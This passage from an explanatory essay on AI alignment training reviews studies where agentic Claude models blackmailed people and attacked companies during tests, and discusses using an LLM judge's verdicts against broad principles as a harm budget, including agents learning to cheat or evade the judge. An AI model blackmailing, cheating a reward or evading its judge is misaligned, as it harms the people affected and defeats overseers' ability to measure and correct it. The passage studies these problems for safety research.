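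Kutasov and colleagues trace the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. Good behavior in chat had not carried over reliably to an agent that could act. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training chats led to a small but significant improvement, even though the tools were never useful for the task.

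These methods have limits. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that Claude's behavior might not always match the document. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, but later models such as Opus 4.7 still attacked real companies during tests.

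Lindsey (2026) is less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which discusses the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, Lindsey judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

This is compatible with the two experiments. Kutasov and colleagues tried many kinds of training data and recommended those that generalized furthest, while some of the others hardly worked. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution, misbehavior rose from about 1 to 19 percent. Broad transfer is therefore possible, but a developer can't assume it without testing.

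### A budget for breaking broad principles

Neither experiment used a cost or a budget. A developer could try to add a cost by giving a language model a set of broad principles, asking it whether each episode violated any of them, and using the answer as the cost. The developer wouldn't have to list harms such as deleted backups or leaked salaries, as long as the model recognized that the affected people would object.

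The criteria Jagadeesh and colleagues used were broad in purpose, but each conversation came with a specific description of what a good answer should do and which failures to avoid. A judge looking for unlisted harms would have no such description, so its task would be quite different from the one they measured. Their general-helpfulness control failed, which suggests that a vaguer standard may not be enough.

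Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training examples with the model that scored answers in Anthropic's ordinary training on human preferences. This worked even worse than only checking that the AI had not misbehaved. They believe the scoring model, much like Claude, had a poor sense of appropriate behavior in these unfamiliar dilemmas.

A budget also requires a more accurate judge than a reward does, because the judge's mean bias shifts the true rate of harm (Han, Proposition 1). Nobody can measure that bias for an unidentified harm.

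The problem is worst when harm is rare. Suppose an agent does unlisted harm in 2 percent of episodes, and the judge catches 60 percent of these cases and wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless episodes. The average score is then about 4.1 percent. Halving the harm would lower the average only to about 3.6 percent, so a developer who wants that reduction has to set the budget at that level.

That budget works only if the false-alarm rate barely changes. If it rises from 3 to 3.6 percent, even a perfectly behaved agent slightly exceeds the budget. If it falls to 2.4 percent, the agent is already within the budget, so the multiplier goes to zero and the harm remains at 2 percent. A new kind of task could easily cause a change of this size.

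Like other judges of agents' work, a judge that applies broad principles would need the full record of actions and the user's wishes. It would also have to stay accurate while training rewards the agent for evading it. Training the agent itself on principles avoids some of this pressure when no judge scores its behavior, as in the constitution documents. But this approach doesn't give the developer a rate of harm to limit.

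A developer could test whether a broad principle covers unlisted harms by choosing a harm that a program can check but the judge's instructions do not mention, such as the loss of a simulated user's edits in OpenAI's Codex training. The judge would be asked only whether the user would object to anything the agent had done, and its answers could serve as a cost that training must keep within a budget. The program would record lost edits separately, and this record would not be used in training. It would show how many losses the judge detected at first, and whether losses then became rarer or only shifted to cases the judge missed.
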